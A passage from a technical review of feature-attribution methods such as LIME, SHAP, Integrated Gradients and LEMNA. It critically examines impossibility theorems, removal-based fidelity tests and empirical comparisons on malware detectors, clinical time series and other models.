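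The framework leaves out some important methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well in Warnecke and colleagues' comparison, and a similar method called DeepLIFT. Both pass scores back through a network's layers using their own rules, and can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

### No explanation is accurate everywhere

Han and colleagues used the framework to prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let

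$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell\bigl(f(x),g(x)\bigr)$$

be the worst error of the best simple model, taken over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

The proof takes the input where the explanation is most wrong and defines a new neighbourhood that stretches from $x_0$ to that input. The error at that input is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$, because no simple model has a smaller worst error. For example, suppose a model computes $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 3, and a method explains its output at $x=1$ with the tangent, $2x-1$. The tangent is off by only 0.01 at 1.1, but by 4 at 3. Even the line with the smallest worst error over the whole range, $3x-1.125$, is off by 1.125 at three points.

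The theorem assumes almost nothing about the model, the data or the measure of error, so it applies very widely but establishes only a modest conclusion. The bad neighbourhood may be far from the original input, or consist of inputs that nobody cares about. If the model is itself linear, $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is zero and the theorem rules out nothing.

An experiment in the same paper shows more clearly why this matters in practice. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 demographic, economic and health features. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Each group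 did best on the test that resembled its own neighbourhood, so a comparison between a general and a tailored method can depend on which method's neighbourhood the test uses.

### Matching the method to the type of input

Han and colleagues propose a sanity check, called model recovery, for choosing among methods. If a classifier is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, the method should return that classifier.

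For the linear model $3x_1+0.5x_2$ at the input (2, 10), the plain gradient gives the model's weights, 3 and 0.5. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and the methods that switch features off give 6 and 5, the weights multiplied by the input. Han and colleagues count this as a failure. That seems harsh, because 6 and 5 are the correct amounts that the features add compared with zero, and dividing them by the input gives back the weights unless a feature is zero.

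Their other, more serious example is a model that computes $\sin(\pi x)$, which outputs 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$. A method that only switches the feature off ($x=0$) and on ($x=1$) would show that it has no effect, although the output at $x=0.5$ is 1.

For continuous features, they therefore recommend methods that add noise, and for yes-or-no features, methods that switch features off. For features with several distinct values, such as the four possible letters at a position in DNA, they found none of the eight methods suitable. They advise users to build a new method by choosing the simple models, the neighbourhood, the measure of error and how to combine a change with the input.

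This is an argument for tailoring methods to a type of data rather than to a field of knowledge. A method designed for features with four values would work as well on patients' blood groups as on DNA.

### Why SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk that an applicant will default, and the applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower that prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a hypothesis test. The bank must use only a feature attribution to decide between two hypotheses, that the predicted risk rises with income for inputs close to this applicant's or that it falls.

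They score the user's rule by two probabilities. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it. Each is the worst case over all models for which that answer is correct. Guessing without using the attribution always gives a specificity and sensitivity that sum to 1. For example, flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, while always answering "rises" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

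The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A *complete* method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A *linear* method treats features separately when the model does: if the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any such method, and any rule for reading its scores,

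$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Two small models show why. Both have one feature, the input is $x=1$ and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs $x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.1 at $x=0.9$, then follows $2-x$. Around $x=1$, A is rising and B is falling, but completeness forces the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both models. The question is about the model's behaviour near the input, but the score also depends on its output at the baseline, so one can produce any score by bending the model between the two points and leaving it unchanged near the input. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

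The proof assumes a continuous feature, a baseline that lies at least partly outside the region the user asks about, and a class of models flexible enough to include such bent functions. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. The proof does not cover observational Shapley values (also called conditional SHAP), although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

One of their own examples seems to fall outside these assumptions. Liu and colleagues studied cancer trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. Each criterion is a yes-or-no feature, since a trial either applies it or drops it, so the theorem as proved does not apply. The conclusion is still unreliable because interactions can cancel out, as they did for gender in the admissions rule described earlier.

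The more general objection is that worst cases may be rare, and trained networks may not look like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues give two replies. The first uses the simple models $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of the score at $x=1$ disagrees with the direction of the model between a quarter and a half of the time.

Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 inputs per dataset, they moved features up and down by up to 10% of their range and measured how the output changed. They then used the attributions to predict the direction of the change and to identify the features that mattered most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On the tabular datasets, LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient sometimes did much better. On the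 images, no method did clearly better than guessing, but the features were individual pixels, which may have been too small for any method to succeed.

For small enough changes, the plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the input. Complete and linear methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do no better than guessing, however small the change, because they also depend on a baseline that remains far from the input.

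### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out. To check whether a feature matters, for instance, one can set it to random values near its present one and see whether the output moves. This test never raises a false alarm. With $n$ runs of the model, its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

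where $\delta$ is the size of the region to search, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output worth detecting, and $L$ is the steepest slope the model can have.

Suppose the slope is at most 1, the feature may change by 5% and the user cares about changes in output of at least 1%. Each run has a 40% chance of detecting a sensitive feature, so five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the chance per run falls to roughly $0.4^{10}$, or one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

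This procedure needs no gradients and no knowledge of the domain. It works on any model with a bounded slope, yet it succeeds where SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail. Those two methods lose information that is available from the model's outputs when they compress the outputs into one score per feature.

### What valid queries guarantee

The theorem by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, mentioned earlier in connection with impossible network packets, concerns where a method collects its information. They describe an explanation method as a series of requests to the model, each of which returns an output, a gradient or some other internal quantity for particular inputs. Each request may depend on earlier replies and on random draws, but on nothing else about the model.

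Suppose two models return the same reply to every request about valid inputs. If the method makes only such requests when it explains one of them, then with the same random draws it gives both the same explanation. This is because the first request is the same for both models, so the reply is the same, so the next request is the same, and so on until the method stops.

A method that sometimes makes an invalid request has a weaker guarantee. Its explanations of the two models can differ in at most the share of runs that contain an invalid request, using the smaller of the two models' shares. That share can be large even when invalid requests are rare, because a run counts if it contains just one. If LIME makes 1,000 altered copies of an input and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being invalid, 63% of runs will contain at least one invalid copy.

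Methods that use gradients can give different attributions for two models even when the models' outputs agree on every valid input. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give a case where the only valid inputs are those with $v=0$. The functions 0 and $v$ agree on all of them, but their gradients differ. Such a difference can change an attribution even when every point the method visits is valid. Suppose a dataset records the same quantity twice, as $u$ and $v$, so valid inputs always have $u=v$. One model outputs $u$ and another outputs $v$. Integrated Gradients follows a path of valid inputs from (0,0) to (1,1), but it gives the scores (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. The scores differ because the gradient with respect to each variable measures the effect of changing that variable alone, which would produce an invalid input.

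"Valid" here means only that an input obeys the declared rules. A record can obey all of them and still be extremely unusual or correspond to no real network traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues treat these as separate checks.

A corollary extends the theorem to fidelity tests. If both the method and the test use only valid inputs, two models that give the same outputs on those inputs get the same fidelity score. Many tests also use invalid inputs. Suppose the packets in a connection have a minimum length of 400 bytes, a mean of 600 and a maximum of 900. A test that replaces the maximum with its average over the dataset, say 500, creates a connection whose longest packet is shorter than the mean packet length. The result then depends partly on how the model handles an impossible record, and two detectors that behave identically on all real traffic could get different fidelity scores. El-Mahmoud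 and colleagues acknowledge that their own test, which replaces features with averages, can also break such relations between features.

As with stability, neither result shows that the explanation is accurate, since a method that scored every feature zero would satisfy the theorem.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

A surrogate's error is usually an average over altered inputs, but readers often rely on the surrogate for a small subset of them. An explanation such as "approved because of high income and low debt" suggests that other applicants with high income and low debt would also be approved. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) distinguish two kinds of error. *Fidelity error* is the surrogate's average error over the whole neighbourhood. *Relevance error* is how far the model's output differs from the original one, on average, among the inputs that fit the explanation. In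 the loan example, a relevance error of 0.02 means that the model rejects 2% of the applicants with high income and low debt.

They proved that, for yes-or-no features,

$$\text{relevance error}\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\times\text{fidelity error},$$

where $k$ is the number of features in the explanation and $\sigma$ sets how closely the altered inputs resemble the original. The factor is easy to understand. An altered input keeps each feature unchanged with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, so at least a fraction $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$ of the neighbourhood agrees with the original on all $k$ features. In the worst case, all of the surrogate's error falls on the inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

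With five features and $\sigma=0$, half of all features change and the factor is 32, so a fidelity error of 0.02 allows a relevance error of up to 0.64. With $\sigma=3$, only about 5% of features change and the factor drops to 1.3. The bound also holds only if the surrogate matches the model exactly at the original input, which LIME does not guarantee. In experiments, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than the two methods designed by Koriche and colleagues, but it consistently did worse on relevance.

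The average can also include unrealistic inputs, which cause the problems described earlier. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) adds that a surrogate fitted closely to the model's behaviour on such inputs may fit realistic ones less well. It suggests a mirrored measure, which takes a real input and tests how well explanations generated for nearby points predict the model's output on it.

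Both problems affect the earlier comparison between LIME and LEMNA on PDF files. That comparison averages each surrogate's error over altered files, so it does not show how well either surrogate predicts the detector's output on real files that share the highlighted features.

### Ranking correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers three properties that a ranking of features should have when developers retrain a model. The ranking should be faithful, meaning that features with higher attributions rank higher; stable, meaning that it is the same for every retrained version of the model; and complete, which here means only that it ranks every pair of features without ties.

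It has been proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if two features are so closely related that some versions of the model give one the higher attribution and some give it to the other. Suppose these features are income and the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income, and a stable ranking must do so for every version. But in some versions the debt-to-income ratio has the higher attribution, so the ranking is unfaithful to those.

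The proof takes four lines and a computer has checked it. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. They suggest averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the features cannot be separated. Switching to conditional SHAP does not help if the two features have equal effects and play symmetrical roles.

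If the effects differ enough, the order becomes stable, but the paper is unclear about how large the difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9, one of its simulations has no reversals once the effects differ by 0.2, while another has reversals 48% of the time at that difference.

This result limits what a single ranking can show about a family of models, but it does not rule out a faithful explanation of an individual model. If two retrained models rely on different features, a faithful method should rank the features differently for each.

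### Do these limits come from generality?

Tailoring alone does not avoid any of these limits. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to every method that explains a complicated model with a simpler one, so it covers LEMNA as well as LIME. The collinearity result applies to every method that ranks features, regardless of how it produces the ranking.

Whether the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to a method does not depend on how general the method is. LIME and the plain gradient are general, but the theorem does not apply to them because neither is complete in the required sense. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' version of Integrated Gradients is tailored to network traffic, but its scores still add up to the difference between two outputs, and it still treats features separately when the model does. The theorem therefore applies to its continuous features once its baseline is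 fixed.

Domain knowledge can weaken some of these limits. If only valid inputs matter, $d(f,\mathcal G)$ in the no-free-lunch theorem should be the worst error over valid inputs, which may be much smaller. In the earlier example of a detector that checks for TCP and a flag, every linear model is off by at least 0.25 on at least one of the four combinations. But only three of them can occur, and on those the detector's output equals the flag, so a linear model fits perfectly and the limit disappears. Someone who knows lending can also decide that income and the debt ratio belong together and report them as one item, which removes the need to rank one above the other.

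The impossibility theorem is harder to escape in this way, because doing so requires knowledge about the model, not only about the world. If a user knew that a model's output never falls as $x$ grows, that would rule out model B and remove the ambiguity. A lender may well know that default risk rises with debt, but this doesn't mean the network learned it, unless its developers forced it to during training.

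These results do not support the strong form of the claim, that general methods are always less faithful. They fit the weak form better, because each limit depends on a particular mismatch, such as a baseline far from the region in question or a neighbourhood full of impossible inputs. But removing the mismatch often requires knowledge of the question rather than the domain. For example, a fraud analyst who wants to know whether a smaller payment would have passed can change the amount and rerun the model without any special theory of fraud. The analyst needs domain expertise to decide which other features, such as the account balance after the payment, must change with the amount.

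## Evidence from removing features

The theorems show when a general method can fail, but not how often it fails on real models or whether tailored methods do better on them. Most experiments on these questions use removal tests.

### How a removal test works

If a model relies on a feature, deleting the feature should change the model's output. A removal test therefore ranks the features of an input by their attributions, deletes the top $k$ and runs the model again. Warnecke and colleagues call the result descriptive accuracy:

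$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x)=f_c\bigl(x\text{ with its top }k\text{ features set to }0\bigr),$$

where $f_c$ is the model's score for the class it chose originally. They compute this for larger and larger $k$, average it over many inputs and measure the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the score drop early, so a smaller area is better.

Suppose a detector gives a file a score of 0.9 for "malicious", to which features A, B and C contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Deleting them in that order leaves scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.17. Deleting them in the reverse order leaves 0.8, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.43. An explanation affects this average only through the order in which it ranks the features, so one that gave them scores of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 would do as well as the correct one.

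Another common pair of measures looks at deletion from both sides. For $n$ inputs,

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^+_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl|f(x_i)-f(x_i\text{ without its top }k)\bigr|,$$

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^-_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl|f(x_i)-f(x_i\text{ with only its top }k)\bigr|.$$

Fidelity+ measures whether the top features are necessary for the output (higher is better), and Fidelity− measures whether they are sufficient (lower is better). *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023), a software library for explaining time-series models, offers similar measures called comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

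These scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. With $k=1$, any explanation of the earlier AND model gets the best possible Fidelity+ and the worst possible Fidelity−, because that model needs both features. The reverse is true for the OR model. The scores can rank methods on the same model, but a method that scores higher on one model than on another has not necessarily explained the first model better.

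### Unfamiliar inputs and how to avoid them

The main flaw of removal tests is that models are rarely trained on inputs with deleted features. A change in the output may come from losing the feature or from the unusual value that replaced it. Suppose a hospital model reads a deleted heart rate as 0. It may predict death because a heart rate of 0 means the heart has stopped, even if the patient's actual heart rate had little influence on the original prediction. The impossible packet lengths described earlier cause the same problem.

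Removing features produces stranger inputs for some kinds of data than for others. Warnecke and colleagues set features of PDF files and Android apps to 0, and the result often describes another possible file. In Android bytecode, they replaced instructions with an instruction that does nothing. In C code, they replaced words with a vector of zeros, which doesn't represent any word in the language.

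One remedy is to delete the top-ranked features from every training example, train a new model on what remains and measure how much accuracy drops. The new model has been trained on inputs with gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. This takes a lot of computation: comparing six methods on four systems at five levels of deletion would require 120 training runs. It also tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose two features always match and the original model uses only the first. A faithful explanation ranks the first feature at the top, but when that feature is deleted, the new model learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the explanation gets a bad score despite being faithful.

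Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining. Experimenters train the existing model a little longer on inputs with random features deleted, then use that one model to test every explanation method at every level of deletion. The fine-tuned model stays closer to the original than a retrained model does, but it may no longer rely on the same features.

Experimenters can also leave the model unchanged and choose better fill-in values. Enguehard's library lets them draw these values from a distribution, add noise and average the results of several runs. It can also give less weight to altered inputs that lie unusually far from real data. These methods require extra runs of the model, and the weighting also requires real examples. Realistic values can also hide a feature's influence. If the fill-in method accurately reproduces a deleted reading from its neighbours, the output stays the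 same and the reading looks unimportant, even if the model relies on it.

### LEMNA against LIME and Integrated Gradients

Warnecke and colleagues used none of these remedies, but their study is still useful because it compares LEMNA with five general methods. Of the four security systems, Drebin+ and DAMD detect Android malware, Drebin+ from properties such as the permissions an app requests and DAMD from raw bytecode. Mimicus+ is the rebuilt PDF detector, and VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code. The table gives the area under the descriptive-accuracy curve, where lower is better.

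| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Plain gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 |

Integrated Gradients did better than LEMNA on all four systems. Its lead was largest on DAMD, where deleting the instructions that LEMNA ranked highest barely changed the output. Apps in that dataset have up to 520,000 features, and LEMNA learned from only 500 altered copies of each app. This fits the earlier suggestion that Integrated Gradients benefited from access to the network.

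LEMNA also did worse than LIME on all four systems. Access cannot explain this difference, because both methods used only the model's outputs. Both were also fitted to 500 copies of the input with randomly deleted features. This counts against the strong form of the claim even if the claim is limited to methods with equal access. But LEMNA beat SHAP on three systems, so the comparison depends on which general method is chosen. SHAP had particular difficulty with Drebin+. It gave every feature of one harmless app a score of zero, which can happen when none of the altered copies changes the verdict.

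Guo and colleagues had reported the opposite result for LEMNA and LIME. They argued that no existing explanation method worked well on recurrent networks, which process sequences such as code, and that LEMNA significantly outperformed those methods in every setting they tried. They compared surrogate errors and also ran three tests on the selected features: deleting them from an input, pasting them into an input of the opposite class, and keeping them while filling in everything else at random. In these tests, they mainly compared LEMNA with LIME and with a random selection of features. They did not test Integrated Gradients, partly because they wanted a method for networks whose internals are unavailable.

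LEMNA's design suggests some reasons for the conflict. It makes altered copies of the input as LIME does, then fits $K$ linear models to their outputs at once:

$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(\beta_k\cdot x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \sum_{j=2}^{M}|\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}|\le S\ \text{ for each }k.$$

Here $\beta_k$ contains the weights of one linear model, $\pi_k$ is that model's share of the mixture, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. The fitting algorithm assigns each copy to one of the linear models, refits each model to its copies, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. LEMNA then picks the linear model that best approximates the classifier around the input and ranks the features by that model's weights.

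The flexibility comes from assigning different copies to different models, since averaging linear models with fixed weights would only produce another linear model. For example, a single line fits the V-shaped function $|x|$ badly, but the lines $y=x$ and $y=-x$ together fit it perfectly. At $x=2$, the explanation would be the slope of $y=x$.

The inequality on the right is the fused lasso. Because the differences between neighbouring weights add up, no two weights in the same linear model can differ by more than $S$. Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 0.0001 for code, and Warnecke and colleagues set it to 0.001. Taken literally, these limits make all the weights in a model nearly equal, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. For one malicious Android app, LEMNA scored 2,048 instructions above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored only 14 that high. Explanations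 like LEMNA's are likely to do badly in a removal test, which would delete many unimportant neighbours along with each important instruction.

For the PDF detector, Warnecke and colleagues also made the constraint too loose to have an effect, so the mixture itself may have been the problem there. If the six linear models that Guo and colleagues used share 500 copies equally, each has about 83 copies to estimate up to 135 weights from. A model with so little data can fit its copies closely with the wrong weights. This could explain how LEMNA had a smaller error than LIME in one study and a worse removal score in the other. Warnecke and colleagues also ran LEMNA twice on the same PDF file, and some of the top features from one run had very little weight in the other, which fits this explanation.

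Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA and used three linear models instead of six. Using fewer models is unlikely to explain the poor scores, because it leaves more copies for each model and Guo and colleagues had reported that LEMNA was not sensitive to its settings. Some other difference between the two versions could still be partly responsible.

The results do not fit the weak form of the claim either. LEMNA is built to account for dependence between neighbouring features, so it should have done best, relative to LIME, on the two systems that process code as a sequence. Yet its largest deficit, 0.193, was on VulDeePecker, one of those two systems. This suggests that the fused lasso is a poor way to represent how code works, though a better representation might still help.

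### Graph-specific explanations of software flaws

In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), including two members of the same team, asked whether neural networks that read programs as graphs need graph-specific explanations. The nodes of such a graph are parts of a program, and the edges show its grammar, the order of execution or the flow of data. The researchers compared nine general white-box methods with three designed for graph networks: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Graph-LRP. They did not retest LEMNA.

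Their version of descriptive accuracy measures how much performance the network loses as they delete more of the top-ranked nodes, so here a larger area is better.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Best general method | Best graph-specific method | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 55.7% | Integrated Gradients, 0.31 | PGExplainer and Graph-LRP, 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ReVeal | 84.7% | CAM, 0.29 | PGExplainer, 0.16 | 0.18 |
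| BGNN4VD | 88.1% | SmoothGrad, 0.34 | GNNExplainer, 0.29 | 0.19 |

On this test, the general and graph-specific methods both averaged 0.16 over all three networks, so someone who had to choose a method in advance would have had little reason to prefer either kind. On ReVeal, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both did better than eight of the nine general methods. Ganz and colleagues concluded that the graph-specific methods were inferior, but this is true only in comparison with the best general method for each network, which was different each time.

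Another reason for caution is that on ReVeal, a random ranking beat every method except CAM, which traces a prediction back to the features in the network's last hidden layer. Devign was only slightly better than guessing at finding flaws, so the methods may have had little to explain.

LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) and Graph-LRP are more closely comparable because they use similar rules, but Graph-LRP scores whole walks through the graph instead of separate nodes. They scored equally on Devign and ReVeal, and LRP was slightly ahead on BGNN4VD (0.25 against 0.23). However, the test works only with node scores, so Ganz and colleagues had to convert each walk into node scores, which lost the information about walks that is the reason for using Graph-LRP.

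Ganz and colleagues found one clear case of unfaithfulness in both groups. The explanations often gave the most weight to the root nodes of the grammar trees, yet deleting those nodes reduced accuracy by only 8%, 5% and 0% on the three systems. Ganz and colleagues suggest that scores from lower nodes had accumulated at the root.

They still favoured the graph-specific methods in some respects, because these gave more weight to edges that matter to a programmer, such as data-flow edges. This suggests that the explanations are plausible, but not necessarily faithful, since the networks may not use those edges. *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, notes that the competing methods each highlight different parts of the code.

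### Opposite effects in time series

Removal tests can also go wrong when some features support a prediction and others oppose it. Suppose removing one of a patient's readings lowers the predicted risk of death by 0.3, and removing another raises it by 0.3. Removing both at once then produces no change. If removing either of two minor readings lowers the risk by 0.05, removing both changes it by 0.1, so a method that wrongly ranked these two first would score better. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argued that this cancellation had caused researchers to underrate Integrated Gradients on time series.

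Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the readings one at a time and adds up the changes:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\|F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\bigr\|_1.$$

Here $x_k$ is the input without its $k$ top-ranked readings, $F$ lists the probabilities of all classes, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. Readings are ranked by the absolute value of their attributions. If we count only the probability of death, the two important readings in the example now score 0.6 and the two minor ones 0.1.

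Jang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on hospital records from the MIMIC-III database to predict which patients would die. They compared Integrated Gradients with several methods designed for time series. ExtrMask learns which readings it can replace, and with what values, while preserving the prediction. ContraLSP also learns to mask readings, but is designed to keep the altered series more realistic. TimeX++ trains a surrogate to imitate the network. TIMING is their time-aware version of Integrated Gradients. The table compares their CPD with an older measure, the share of predictions that stay the same after removing all the top readings at once.

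| Method | CPD for 50 readings (higher is better) | Unchanged after removing 10% (lower is better) | Unchanged after removing 20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| ExtrMask | 0.204 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.981 | 0.921 |

The older measure ranks ExtrMask first when 10% of the readings are removed and ContraLSP first when 20% are removed, although ContraLSP has the lowest CPD of the five methods. The predicted class's probability also falls more with those two. With 20% of the readings removed, the average drop was 0.234 for ExtrMask and 0.127 for ContraLSP, but only 0.001 for Integrated Gradients.

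To show that cancellation was responsible, Jang and colleagues took the same Integrated Gradients scores and ranked them by signed value instead of absolute value. The share of unchanged predictions after 10% removal fell from 0.974 to 0.855. The attributions contained no new information, but Integrated Gradients now beat ExtrMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ on the older measure. A user who wants to know which readings support a prediction should rank by sign anyway, so even if the older measure is reasonable for that purpose, Integrated Gradients comes out ahead at this level of removal.

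The new metric needs some caution because its designers also developed TIMING, which extends the method the metric favours, Integrated Gradients. The metric replaces readings with zeros and adds up the resulting changes in the model's output, some of which may be reactions to unfamiliar inputs. When the team used averages instead of zeros, Integrated Gradients' score fell from 0.342 to 0.172. Jang and colleagues also acknowledge that a method could inflate its score by alternating between supporting and opposing readings. This probably works because it keeps the output in a range where it changes easily.

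Not all general methods do well on CPD. On the hospital data, LIME scored only 0.071, well behind ExtrMask, while GradSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses gradients, scored 0.327. As in the security study, access to gradients seems to matter more than generality.

TIMING is a better test of domain knowledge than LEMNA because it changes only one part of an existing method. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero scales up the whole series at once, so the pattern over time keeps its shape throughout. TIMING holds some segments of consecutive readings at their real values while it scales up the rest, and combines the results for many random choices of segments. The altered series therefore stay closer to real ones, and the network receives both intact and broken patterns. However, the scores no longer add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the real series and the baseline.

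Jang and colleagues also tried a version that holds random single readings fixed instead of segments. It scored at most 0.354, compared with 0.342 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.366 for TIMING, so half of TIMING's gain came from treating consecutive readings as a unit. The full gain of 0.024 is barely larger than the standard error of each score, 0.021. It shrinks to 0.005 when the fill-in values are averages.

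Other datasets gave larger differences. With 10% of the readings removed, TIMING raised CPD from 0.752 to 1.578 on the Boiler dataset and from 0.500 to 0.674 on Wafer, but only from 0.405 to 0.409 on Freezer. It had the higher average on all six real datasets. This is good evidence that a tailored version can improve on a general method, at least by this metric. But the comparison between segments and single readings covers only the hospital data, so it does not show how much of the larger gains came from knowledge about time.

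Results on an artificial dataset called Switch-Feature are harder to interpret. The experimenters knew which readings determined the correct labels, and ContraLSP found far more of them than Integrated Gradients did, scoring 0.851 against 0.433 on a measure of recall. Yet ContraLSP had a lower CPD, 0.158 against 0.196. Jang and colleagues point out that a network may not use the readings that determine the labels. If this network did not, ContraLSP described the data better and Integrated Gradients described the network better. But the network may also have used those readings, in which case CPD failed to give a higher score to the method that found more of them.

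### When the test decides the result

A removal test can also fail to separate good explanations from bad ones. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested LIME and SHAP on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. With only 253 records, the study is small. They replaced the top $k$ features with their averages and calculated

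$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x\text{ without its top }k)|}{|f(x)|},$$

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, the score for SHAP was 0.620 whether they removed 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features. LIME's scores were between 0.620 and 0.622.

Ralinirina and colleagues argue that the model is overconfident, with outputs so close to 0 or 1 that removing features shifts them by about the same proportion, whichever features are removed. Another possibility is that three features carry nearly all the influence and both methods found them, so the flat line would be a sign of success. Removing three random features would have distinguished these explanations, but the study did not include this control. Removing 82 of the 83 features reveals almost nothing about a ranking, because any two rankings then leave nearly the same input.

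A more basic problem is that the formula gives a high score when removing the top features barely changes the output, when a test of necessity should give a low one. For a neural network, LIME scored 0.984 after three features were removed, so the output had changed by only 1.6% on average. Ralinirina and colleagues interpreted this as showing that the three features were important. They also included the score in an overall "Trust Score", which rated LIME above SHAP for that network.

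A test can also favour methods that delete features in the same way as the test does. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on neural networks that make predictions from relational databases, which are sets of linked tables. Each method gives every column one score for its overall importance. Three of the methods are general: deleting one column at a time, KernelSHAP, and another way of estimating Shapley values. Researchers developed the fourth, mask learning, for this kind of network. It searches for a small set of columns that together preserve the predictions.

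All three general methods and the fidelity test replace a deleted column with a typical value, such as the mean of a numerical column or the most frequent category. Mask learning instead blends in values from randomly chosen rows, so it was tested on a kind of deletion it never used. In several tasks, its Fidelity+ and Fidelity− scores differed clearly from those of the general methods, which tended to agree. Han and colleagues' experiment on life expectancy suggests that using the same replacement rule as the test may have helped the general methods. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues mention the mismatch, but only a second test that filled in values from random rows could show how much it mattered.

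The simplest method is certain to have the advantage when $k=1$. It scores each column by the average absolute change in the output after deleting that column, which is exactly what Fidelity+ measures in this case, so no other method can beat it on the same data.

Ties also distort the test, because mask learning often gives many columns the highest possible score and the test then orders them alphabetically. In a task about Formula 1 drivers, all four methods gave the top score to a driver's finishing positions in earlier races, but alphabetical ordering put that column fourth in mask learning's ranking. With $k=1$, the test would have deleted a different column. Explanations with similar fidelity scores can also differ. In a task about clinical trials, KernelSHAP and mask learning had nearly the same fidelity for the top 20% of columns, but the similarity between their rankings was only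 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) has the closest link between method and test. DeepFaith is a neural network that learns to produce attributions for another model. Its designers call it domain-free and applied the same procedure to images, text and tables. They ranked it against existing methods on ten fidelity metrics, nearly all based on removing features, and averaged the ranks. DeepFaith had the best average rank, or tied for it, in all 12 tasks. On a model that predicts people's age group from health data, for example, its average rank was 1.8, compared with 2.8 for Integrated Gradients.

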